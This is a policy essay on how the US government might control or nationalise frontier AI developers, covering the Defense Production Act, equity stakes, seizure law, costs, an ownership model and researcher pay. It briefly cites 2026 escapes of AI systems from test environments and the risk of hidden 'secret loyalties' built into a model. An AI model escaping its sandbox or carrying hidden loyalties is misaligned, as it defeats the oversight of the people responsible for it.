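Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to speed up production for the Korean War. A company that receives a "rated" order under the Act must normally accept it, even if that means breaking promises to other customers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The president can also allocate goods, services and facilities, but must make specific findings before controlling a civilian market this way.

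For a state AI programme, the Act would be most useful for the purpose the US-China Commission had in mind, obtaining compute, because processors and transformers are existing goods with known specifications and prices. The president can also use the Act to demand information, as Joe Biden did in 2023 when he required developers to report on their most powerful models. (Trump revoked the order in 2025.)

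It is much less clear whether the Act lets the government demand a different kind of model. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon would have a strong case if it demanded priority access to Claude as it stands. If it demanded the same Claude without the two restrictions, Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are among its regular terms. The Pentagon's case for demanding a retrained Claude would be weaker still, because Anthropic doesn't sell one. No court has ruled on these questions.

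Even if the government won, a rated order would leave the company's owners and managers in place, and they would still choose the research. The government would also have to describe in advance what it wanted, which is easy if it wants a thousand processors but very hard if it wants an idea nobody has had yet.

A company can contest an order in court, and Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, noted that governments had used it in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defence. This wide use has depended on support from both parties. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Hegseth would destroy that support if he used the Act against American companies (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). Democrats are about to control both houses, so he would risk losing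 the power if he did.

### Shares, vetoes and the proposals of 2026

The government can also become a part-owner, but a small shareholder cannot choose a company's experiments or dismiss its chief executive. The government took no board seat in the Intel deal and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Congress did not vote on the Intel stake. The government funded the $8.9 billion purchase with $5.7 billion in chip subsidies that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government can buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its factories (Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*). This clause protects the public interest in domestic chip production without requiring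 officials to know how to make chips.

The "golden share" in U.S. Steel is more targeted. The government holds no ordinary equity but can veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block a foreign sale or the release of a dangerous model, but it would not help them build a better one.

Such deals are now common. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, complained that the administration had improvised a portfolio without legislation, and that a government that owns part of one competitor is no longer a neutral regulator. He expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes. Congress can also forbid them or restrict the funds used to buy them. Lawsuits are harder to bring, since a company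 that agreed to a deal is unlikely to sue over it.

No AI developer had joined the list by the start of December. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rivals to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. Any deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. Nearly five months later Mint still described the stake only as something Altman had discussed.

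Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of 18 June would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work.

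Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax, so the government would not pay for the shares. The companies would certainly challenge this, and could argue that it was really expropriation, or that it was a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing and noted that Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to 10% of any company. Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

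Trump's position has shifted repeatedly. In June he spoke of a possible partnership between AI firms and the public. Asked on 23 November about a stake in Nvidia, he said, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued", then added that it was probably not too late. No agreement had followed by 1 December. Yet according to CBS News, the White House had just played an instrumental role in returning Jensen Huang to his job as Nvidia's chief executive. It had this influence without owning any Nvidia shares, whereas the government's 10% stake in Intel did not come with a board seat.

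### The steel mills and the duty to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman reported this to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three.

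Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman to act. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to give presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when he acted with the authority of Congress, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when he acted against its expressed or implied will.

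A president who seized an AI laboratory by executive order would probably fall into Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A surviving provision of the Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, and government lawyers might try to apply it to a data centre or a laboratory. However, the provision covers goods for the armed forces, so it would be a poor basis for taking over a company that mainly serves civilians, and a lasting takeover would need a new statute.

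When Truman seized the steel mills, Sawyer asked the presidents of the companies to go on running them as managers for the United States. Truman needed no steelmakers of his own because he wanted the mills to keep doing what they already did. A government that seized an AI laboratory in an emergency could also leave the existing managers in charge, provided that they agreed to stay and the government wanted no great change in their work.

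Once Congress has authorised a taking with a valid statute, courts will usually decide how much the owners get rather than stop it, so the main obstacle would be the price. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". This usually means fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably owe money even if it only copied the weights. Temporary control can also be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made the government pay for some of the losses a mine suffered during a wartime seizure.

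### What the leading developers would cost

The administration requested a defence budget of about $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, and Trump has called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027. The table compares both figures with what the developers are worth.

| What the government buys | Approximate value | Multiple of a $1 trillion defence budget | Multiple of a $1.5 trillion defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
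| Anthropic, at its first market close | $1.75 trillion | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, at its March valuation or the one it has since sought | $0.85–1.4 trillion | 0.9–1.4 | 0.6–0.9 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $1.95 trillion | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| All three | $4.6–5.1 trillion | 4.6–5.1 | 3.0–3.4 |
| All companies covered by Sanders's bill | about $14 trillion | 14 | 9.3 |

The Anthropic and SpaceX values come from Marketplace. The last row doubles Sanders's estimate that half the companies' stock would be worth $7 trillion. Google and Meta have no separate rows because their AI laboratories have no separate market price. The SpaceX value covers rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so the government would be paying for those too.

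A voluntary purchase would cost more, because shareholders usually want a premium to sell control. At 30% above the market price, Anthropic alone would cost about $2.3 trillion. The government could instead buy just over half of Anthropic for about $0.9 trillion before any premium, which is nearly as much as the 2026 defence budget. Even a 10% stake would cost $175 billion, about 20 times what the government paid for the same share of Intel.

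The United States could borrow these sums. At 4%, interest on the cost of the three companies would be roughly $180–205 billion a year. The companies' profits might cover some of that, but the government would also take on their obligations. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at nearly $900 billion. The share price already reflects these commitments, so they don't simply add to the cost of buying the company.

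Much of the purchase price would also go to the people the programme most needed to keep. Amodei and six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the price set before trading began. Buying them out would free them to leave just as the government took responsibility for the company's research.

### Many levers or one seizure

In 2024 the AI policy research organisation Convergence Analysis argued that forecasts of a single government AI project were unrealistic. It expected soft nationalisation, in which the government would gradually use more levers of control as its security concerns grew, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. It grouped these levers into 13 sets, including oversight, limits on customers, security requirements and shareholdings. Its main reason for the forecast was that a government can get the control it wants without ownership.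 It also noted that Americans generally favour private enterprise, that the parent companies are enormously valuable, and that laboratories such as Google's are closely tied to the rest of their owners' businesses.

Events in 2026 fit the main prediction well. The US government used procurement bans, export controls, requests to delay releases, pressure over appointments and a voluntary accord, but seized nothing. The financial argument against full nationalisation is stronger at current prices than it was in 2024.

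There is less evidence of the predicted build-up of control. The government lifted the export controls on Anthropic, lost one of its two designations in court and did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Its actions also worked against each other. It restricted exports of Anthropic's models as too dangerous in the wrong hands while removing them from its own military. A government might reasonably keep a powerful model from everyone else, but it would then be expected to want unrestricted use of the model for its own forces. Having many legal powers does not help a government much if different officials use them for different purposes.

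A further objection is that the legal and financial obstacles matter only in fairly normal times. If a president and Congress came to believe that AI threatened the country's survival, they could pass a seizure law within days and argue about compensation later. Convergence Analysis answered that concern would probably build over several years, during which governments would try the milder measures. The events of 2026 don't settle this, because Congress never faced that choice. If the federal government did move towards ownership, the first visible sign would probably be a bill in Congress to restore the power to requisition property, or a request to Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to buy shares.

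## Ownership, contractors or partnership

A government with legal authority over frontier AI work still has to decide who will do it. Officials could run the laboratories themselves or hire a company to run them. They could also merge the developers, make them compete for contracts, or buy shares and leave the managers in place. The choice determines who picks the experiments, who pays for them, and whom the government can dismiss when the work goes badly.

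### Five forms of programme

A government agency owns the computers and employs the researchers. The president can remove the director quickly, but civil-service rules protect most of the staff. Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed something close to this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

In a contractor-operated laboratory, officials set the goals, while the company or university that runs the site hires the researchers and decides how to meet them. When the contract ends, the government can bring in a different operator, and most of the staff can stay on. The government can therefore replace a failed operator more easily than it could replace a private company, which would keep its team and computers.

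In *IV. The Project*, the part of *Situational Awareness* on government control, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined the cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government merging into a joint venture, which the companies would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Officials and executives would presumably share the decisions, and Congress would pay much of the cost. The government might be able to remove the chief executive, but it could not switch developers, because there would be no other large American one.

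He also compared the future arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which take a different form. The government describes what it wants and several contractors compete for the work, each using its own methods and usually some of its own money. The government dismisses a company by giving the next contract to a rival.

A state shareholder has the least to do. Managers choose the research, customers and investors pay for it, and the state's influence depends on its votes.

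| Form | Who chooses the research | Who pays | Whom the government can dismiss | An early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Officials | Taxpayers | The director; ordinary staff only with difficulty | Experiments wait weeks for approval |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor, within goals that officials set | Taxpayers | The contractor, when its term ends | The agency renews the contract after missed targets |
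| Forced merger | A board of executives and officials | Taxpayers and investors | Individual managers, but not the company | Costs rise and nobody else can take over the work |
| Competing contractors | Each company | Taxpayers for what they order, investors for the rest | Any one company | The same company wins every round |
| Private firms with a state shareholder | Company managers | Customers and investors | Nobody, unless the state has enough votes | Regulators treat the state's company more gently than its rivals |

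A real programme could mix these forms. For example, a government might buy compute for its own laboratory and also give contracts to two private developers.

### When a state should own and when it should contract

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) developed a theory of when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a private supplier. They argued that if the government could write a contract covering everything it cared about, the choice would make no difference, because it could demand the same result from either. Ownership matters because contracts have gaps, and the owner of a facility decides whatever the contract leaves open. A company that operates a government-owned site makes those decisions during its contract, so Hart and colleagues count this as private control. On that reading, a contractor-operated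 laboratory is privately controlled unless the contract reserves most decisions for officials.

In their model one manager runs one facility, such as a prison, and can put effort into two things that the contract cannot specify. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Effort *i* on innovation adds quality worth *β(i)*. The effort itself costs the manager *e + i*, and each extra unit saves or improves less than the one before. Society gains *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i* in total, which is largest when

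*c′ − b′ = 1* and *β′ = 1*.

The prime marks the extra saving, harm or improvement from a little more effort. The manager should therefore stop when another unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs.

Neither a contractor nor a state employee does this. Once the manager has found a saving or an improvement, he and the government bargain over it, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain from agreeing equally. A contractor needs no permission to cut costs. He keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. But nobody will pay him for an improvement that the contract doesn't mention until the government agrees to, so he receives only half of its value. He works until

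*c′ = 1* and *β′/2 = 1*.

A state employee needs permission for everything. Since the government would refuse a saving that did more harm than good, he bargains over the net gain, *c − b*. He is in a weak position, however, because his colleagues learn about his ideas, and the government could replace him and still use part of what he found. Hart and colleagues call the part that it would lose without him *λ*, a number between 0 and 1. He gets half of that part, so he works until

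*(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1* and *(λ/2)β′ = 1*.

The contractor therefore cuts costs too much and innovates too little. The employee does too little of both, and innovates less than the contractor unless he is irreplaceable. So private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting is sure to be better if cost-cutting does little harm. State ownership is sure to be better if the harm nearly cancels the savings and either innovation matters little or the employee is very hard to replace.

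### Skimping on safety: a worked case

In a frontier AI programme, *e* could stand for skimping on safety tests and on guarding the weights, and *i* for research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c = 4√e*, *b = k√e*, *β = 4√i* and *λ = 0.5*. The number *k* sets how harmful the skimping is. At *k = 1*, each dollar saved does 25 cents of harm to everyone else, and at *k = 4* it does a full dollar. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort. This example breaks that assumption, but it still has one best answer for each value of *k* up to 4.)

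The contractor chooses *e = 4* and *i = 1*. He saves 8, does harm of *2k*, and produces research worth 4. Subtracting his effort of 5 leaves a total of *7 − 2k*. The state employee chooses *e = (4 − k)²/64* and *i = 0.25*, for a total of *7(4 − k)²/64 + 1.75*.

| *k* | Harm per dollar saved | Contractor | State, *λ* = 0.5 | State, *λ* = 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
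| 1 | $0.25 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | $0.63 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | $0.75 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 4 | $1.00 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With *λ* at 0.5, state ownership does better than contracting once *k* passes about 2.5, meaning that every dollar saved does more than about 63 cents of harm. At that point both arrangements deliver less than half of what is possible. The state's research is worth half as much as the contractor's, but the state comes out ahead because it makes fewer harmful savings. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, expected much the same trade-off from nationalising the leading laboratories, with AI perhaps safer but very likely slower and less capable.

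The result is sensitive to *λ*. Good AI researchers are hard to replace, which suggests *λ* is near 1, and ownership is then better once *k* reaches about 1.3. But this holds only if the government can pay researchers their share of what they discover. If fixed salaries prevent that, researchers behave as if *λ* were close to zero. At exactly zero, the state employee makes no effort and the contractor is better until *k* reaches 3.5. The model assumes that money is the only motive, so it understates what a state could get from people who believe in the work or enjoy it.

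Nobody has measured *k* for frontier AI. It could easily be above 4, since a developer that saves a few million dollars on security might lose a model worth billions. Hart and colleagues exclude cases where the harm exceeds the saving, although they note that such cases are easy to analyse. But the government can lower *k* by writing safety into the contract. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons because innovation matters enormously there and the buyer can set precise performance requirements. They favour state employees for foreign policy because nobody can list in advance what diplomats will have to do.

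Frontier AI has something in common with both. Innovation matters as much as in weapons, but officials can specify far less of the work. The case for contracting grows stronger as outsiders get better at testing models and inspecting security.

Contracting also takes competent officials. Hart and colleagues describe a private detention centre in New Jersey where the operator underbid a rival, hired former warehouse guards and gave them too little training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The operator had broken explicit terms on training, and the immigration agency had not done what it could to enforce them. A clause requiring a laboratory to secure its weights would be just as little use to an office that can't tell whether the laboratory has done so.

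Even for prisons, the evidence was thin. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries in fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the state's evaluators discounted the gap because the prisons might have recorded injuries differently.

### What the model leaves out

The main model assumes that the government wants whatever is good for society, and its conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. An official who has to approve every change protects the public only if he is competent and honest. If he wants to use the system to spy on opponents, an employee who can do nothing without permission has less power to resist than a contractor. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic reversed the model's roles, since the supplier wanted to keep its restrictions on use and the customer wanted to remove them. Under state ownership, the Pentagon would have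 got its way whichever side was right.

Hart and colleagues discuss selfish politicians separately. A politician who takes bribes or campaign money will privatise too much, because private owners will pay politicians for the chance of future profits. One who wants to reward supporters with jobs will keep too much in-house. Both temptations exist in frontier AI, where contracts are worth many billions of dollars and data centres could go to friendly districts.

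The model also has a single contractor whose only customer is the government. Existing developers have thousands of customers, who pay for improvements without negotiating with officials. If the market paid the contractor the full value of his research, he would put four times as much effort into it, and in the worked case state ownership would not be the better option until *k* reached about 3.1.

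Suppliers that cut costs at the expense of quality can also lose customers to competitors. Hart and colleagues find that private supply gives the best possible result in the ideal case, where customers can judge quality and suppliers compete fiercely. But customers leave only over faults that affect them. A business will drop a model that writes bad software, yet it may never know or care that the developer's careless testing let a model break into a stranger's computers.

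### Who should command a dangerous technology

Almost nobody proposes to privatise the army. Hart and colleagues explain this with the example of a company that owns a country's nuclear weapons under contract. The company could demand a huge payment in an emergency, and the government might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, which might be too late. But the government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him. They acknowledge that publicly employed generals sometimes stage coups anyway.

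Aschenbrenner applied much the same reasoning to superintelligence, by which he meant AI much smarter than people. He credited start-ups with turning an academic science into a commercial product, but thought them unfit to run the country's most important defence project. He argued that a chief executive should not have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. He also thought that companies could not withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and that competition would push them through the most dangerous period at full speed when they ought to slow down together. He pointed out that courts, elections and officers who refuse unlawful orders have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas the laboratories' governance "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take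 him back within days.

He expected the government project to start by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He argued that start-ups would do the job worse than the government, but did not claim that the government would do it well. He wrote that he was not confident a state project could handle the hardest safety decisions, and that hardly anyone had thought about how to organise one.

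Companies with thousands of employees and trillion-dollar valuations are no longer start-ups. But their size has not made them safe, and the escapes from test environments in 2026 support doubts about their control over their own systems.

His argument about spies is also sound, but it shows only that companies need the government's help, not that the government must own them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. An intelligence agency can vet a private company's staff and warn it about attacks, which would fit the Boeing arrangement that Aschenbrenner himself had in mind.

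A debate about *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, was about the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. One side argued that governments can keep a weapon secret if it depends on one step that rivals find very hard to reproduce. Most military technologies have no such step, so a government would have to control a whole industry to protect them. A commenter replied that frontier AI does have one, because a rival who stole the weights or the most efficient training methods would save an enormous amount of computing. This may be true for a few months after each advance, but it is a less convincing reason for a permanent state programme, since rivals usually catch up within a year.

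Command is harder to settle by contract. Aschenbrenner noted that private firms make components for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. A government might want the same rule for AI, with companies doing the research and officials holding the finished system. But when training ends, the complete model is already on the computers where the company trained it. To apply the nuclear rule, the state would have to control the data centre during training, as it could in a contractor-operated laboratory but not under an ordinary purchase contract.

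### Profit and the public good

Other arguments for nationalisation have little to do with war. In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna summarised their argument as having three parts. The first is that AI, like nuclear technology, has valuable and catastrophic uses. The second is that a handful of firms could turn control of the economy's basic systems into political power. The third is that the public deserves a share of the returns because publicly funded research and everyone's data made the models possible. In a DBS podcast, *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, they also cited AI's strategic importance and replied to critics who say that nationalisation comes too late, isn't feasible, would harm innovation, or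 would give AI an even worse owner.

These reasons support different measures. A tax or a dividend would meet the concern about fairness, and neither requires officials to run a laboratory. Concentrated private power is a reason to break companies up as well as a reason to buy them. Calling AI a public good doesn't settle whether the state should own it either. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Knowledge of how to train a model comes close to meeting this definition, but access to a frontier model does not, because each answer uses computing time and the developer can easily refuse anyone who hasn't paid.

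Safety is the most direct reason for state control, and Khanna accepted it only for the top layer of the industry, the most capable general models. He thought chips and data centres needed export controls and standards, and companies building applications needed competition. He was cautious even about the top layer, arguing that inspectors can fence off a reactor and count the uranium, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is true of older and openly published models. The newest ones are still on a few companies' computers, so a state that owned those companies could control the models for a while.

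In the United States, libertarians object to the claim of ownership. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argued against Senator Bernie Sanders that using humanity's accumulated writing creates no debt to the government, since every inventor builds on earlier work. It also recalled that politicians in the 2010s treated Facebook's dominance as permanent and proposed to regulate it like a utility, but teenagers went elsewhere. A government that paid trillions of dollars for today's leading AI companies could likewise see them lose their lead. This argument is less persuasive to people who fear an accident or a coup, because a company can cause great harm while its lead lasts.

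In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed that if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should save what was useful. They argued that the companies might never be sustainably profitable, since their models lose their value within months and Chinese and open competitors give similar ones away. Under the proposal, research would move into public institutions like the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing like a water or electricity utility. The models would be open and carry no advertising, and officials would limit training according to its costs and benefits.

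The condition has not been met, since investors welcomed Anthropic to the stock market in November. Waiting for a crash would still have a practical advantage, because the government would pay much less for the companies and their researchers would have fewer offers from elsewhere. But the government might inherit the companies' computing commitments, unless it bought them through a bankruptcy court that could cancel those commitments. A crash would also mean that customers weren't covering the companies' costs, so taxpayers would have to cover them.

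The split between research and computing could also cause trouble. Anthropic can move its chips from serving customers to research, but a public laboratory that relied on a separate utility for chips would have to compete with the utility's paying users unless Congress reserved capacity for it.

Schneier and Sanders also wanted the laboratories to stop pursuing AGI and focus on making AI useful. Their programme might do this well and still fall behind the frontier, which they would not regard as a failure. A government that nationalised the companies to win a race with China could not use the same plan.

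Glenn Lockwood, an AI-infrastructure engineer, argued in his comments on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University policy proposal, that the public sector could not build its own "shadow version" of what the industry had achieved collectively. He added that money alone would not fix the public sector's shortage of skilled people. These objections count against a new agency that starts from nothing, whereas a nationalised company would come with a working team, at least at first.

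### The state as a part-owner

Shareholding appeals to governments because it demands little of them. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) described options ranging from small non-voting stakes in developers that benefit from public computing or defence contracts to dividends for every citizen. Returns from the stakes could go into a fund for retraining workers or supplying computing to schools. India may acquire a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for state support. *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (Daily Maverick, 2026) reported that investors on a panel rejected the senator's 50% but thought 5 to 10% realistic as a condition of doing business in America.

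Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic start-ups. More than a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned, according to New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026), whose author works for a campaign group that obtained the official records. The government had attached no conditions, so it could not stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a larger one. Ministers who want a company to stay in the country need a contract that requires it, whether or not they hold shares.

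Shares can make the safety problem worse. In terms of Hart and colleagues' model, a shareholder receives part of *c(e)*, the savings from skimping, while the public bears *b(e)*, the harm. A treasury that depends on the dividends has a reason to tolerate the skimping. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspected that companies offer shares for this reason, expecting favourable policy worth more than the stock they give up. They preferred energy taxes and publicly built AI.

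Kalash saw the same danger in a state that is shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. He proposed a separate fund with limited voting rights, strict barriers between the fund and the regulators, and no bailouts. This protects regulators from pressure but gives up most of the influence that people like the senator want from public ownership, and a passive fund cannot make a laboratory safer. If the aim is control, a veto over specific decisions would achieve more than a dividend and cost less.

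### One project or several

Whether the state owns the laboratories is a separate question from how many there should be. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can own several competing organisations, while a private monopoly faces no competition. Their model has one facility and one buyer, so it describes a merged national project better than it describes today's industry. After a merger, the government and the project would have only each other to deal with, and the project's managers could drive a hard bargain whenever officials wanted to change the plan.

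In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it called a rough research note, the research organisation Forethought concluded that centralising Western AGI development in one project would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also concluded that anyone very confident that centralisation would be good was mistaken.

A merger would reduce racing between American developers. Forethought thought the benefit might be modest. Teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could slow several companies down together. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Competition also rewards safer products if customers can recognise them.

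The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the chips could give the United States a larger lead, which would let it slow down later, when caution matters most. Forethought listed several things that could cancel this advantage. The merged project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly faster, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that the project should pause.

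Whether a single project would be more secure depends on who is trying to break in. It would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought judged that the extra protection would probably keep out criminals and weaker states, but might not make theft by China any less likely, because China would try much harder. Officials could instead require strong security at several companies. That would cost more than protecting one site, but one successful theft would not necessarily expose everybody's work.

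The argument about power is the most persuasive of the three. When there are several developers, each has rivals who know enough to recognise its misconduct and have a commercial reason to expose it. Each also has to keep selling its best models to the public or lose customers to a rival. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and it would work closely with one president. Someone inside it would also find it easier to build in secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions that make an AI system serve one person or group.

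Forethought considered safeguards such as having many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project by law from political lobbying or investing in the media. But a government can abandon a policy more easily than companies can escape competition, and Forethought had seen no plan that was strong enough. Aschenbrenner would reply that having several private developers also concentrates dangerous power, and gives it to people nobody elected. He suggested that the Senate confirm a project's senior officials. Confirmation would help keep out unsuitable people, but it would not replace a rival laboratory that could tell the Senate when those officials were lying.

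Forethought preferred measures that would help whether there was one project or several. It has since published exploratory work on another option, a project run jointly by several governments (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

A government also has reason to start with several competing contractors, because it can merge them later but would struggle to recreate them once it had combined their staff, code and computers. Aschenbrenner objects that a late merger would be chaotic and that spies would already have taken the secrets. A government could meet much of this objection in advance by requiring every developer to vet its staff, adopt common security standards and keep records that would let another team take over its work. These measures would be useful even without a merger, because officials could dismiss a failing contractor without losing what it had learned.

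## Finding and keeping the researchers

A government can transfer a lab's code and contracts by law, but each researcher can choose whether to move with them. A few hundred to a few thousand people know from experience how to build a frontier model. The government project Aschenbrenner describes would need only a few hundred of them. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, which is an upper limit on how many of these people work there.

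Much of what these researchers know is unwritten. Published papers mostly describe methods that worked. A developer's staff also remember which promising ideas failed, and can tell a harmless fluctuation in a training run from the start of a collapse. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written descriptions alone. Frontier AI seems easier to copy, since rivals usually catch up within a year. A state that lost its researchers could therefore recover, but probably not before it had lost its lead.

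American courts don't order employees to keep working, and California, where most frontier AI companies started, doesn't enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. The government would therefore have to persuade researchers to stay, and officials may not know whom to persuade. For *America’s Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. One former researcher told them that the government "doesn’t really know what’s going on in the labs", and that the labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to it.

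### Federal pay and company pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal employees, stops at about $197,000 a year in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, including employees who do no research. A few people get far more. According to the New York Times, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years in 2025.

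The law allows some exceptions to federal pay limits. The federal personnel office can raise the pay of up to 800 critical posts to about $253,000, and can go higher if the president approves in writing. A contractor-operated laboratory has more freedom, because its staff are not federal employees. The government normally reimburses a contractor for no more than about $670,000 a year per employee, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and the contractor can also add its own money. So a programme could pay market salaries without changes to the civil-service laws, if senior officials were willing to approve them.

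If the US government hired a thousand researchers at $2 million each, it would spend $2 billion a year on their salaries. Each would earn ten times the top of the General Schedule and five times the president's salary. The total would still be less than 0.3% of the roughly $725 billion that Tom's Hardware counted in planned 2026 capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A government that can afford the chips can therefore also afford the researchers. The obstacles are law, politics and whether the researchers would agree to join.

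This sum leaves out shares, which are often worth more than a salary. Anthropic's value rose 4.6-fold, from $380 billion in February to about $1.75 trillion in November. The table applies that rise to shares held by a thousand researchers. It doesn't account for the issue of new shares, which would have reduced each employee's gain somewhat.

| What each of 1,000 researchers gets | Total | Share of $725 billion |
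|---|---|---|
| The top General Schedule salary for a year | $0.2 billion | 0.03% |
| $2 million in cash for a year | $2 billion | 0.3% |
| $2 million of shares, granted in February and valued in November | $9.2 billion | 1.3% |
| $8 million of shares to be earned over four years, valued the same way | $37 billion | 5.1% |

Matching the last row would cost 18 times the simple salary bill, although the government would pay it over several years. That is still small compared with the price of the company or its computers. Future gains would probably also be proportionally smaller, because another 4.6-fold rise would take Anthropic's value to about $8 trillion.

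Shares also give researchers a reason to stay, because employees normally earn them over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave early. This is harder for a state to copy, because a nationalised laboratory could promise cash on the same timetable, but employees would have to trust future Congresses to provide the money. Congress could reassure them by putting the full amount into a trust at the start. Even then, researchers who expect AI to transform the economy may think their shares are worth much more than their market price, and would regard fair market value in cash as a loss.

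Anyone who joins a federal agency is also subject to conflict-of-interest law, which generally makes it a crime to do official work that affects one's own investments. A researcher with Anthropic shares would usually have to sell them or get a waiver, and would also give up any she had not yet earned.

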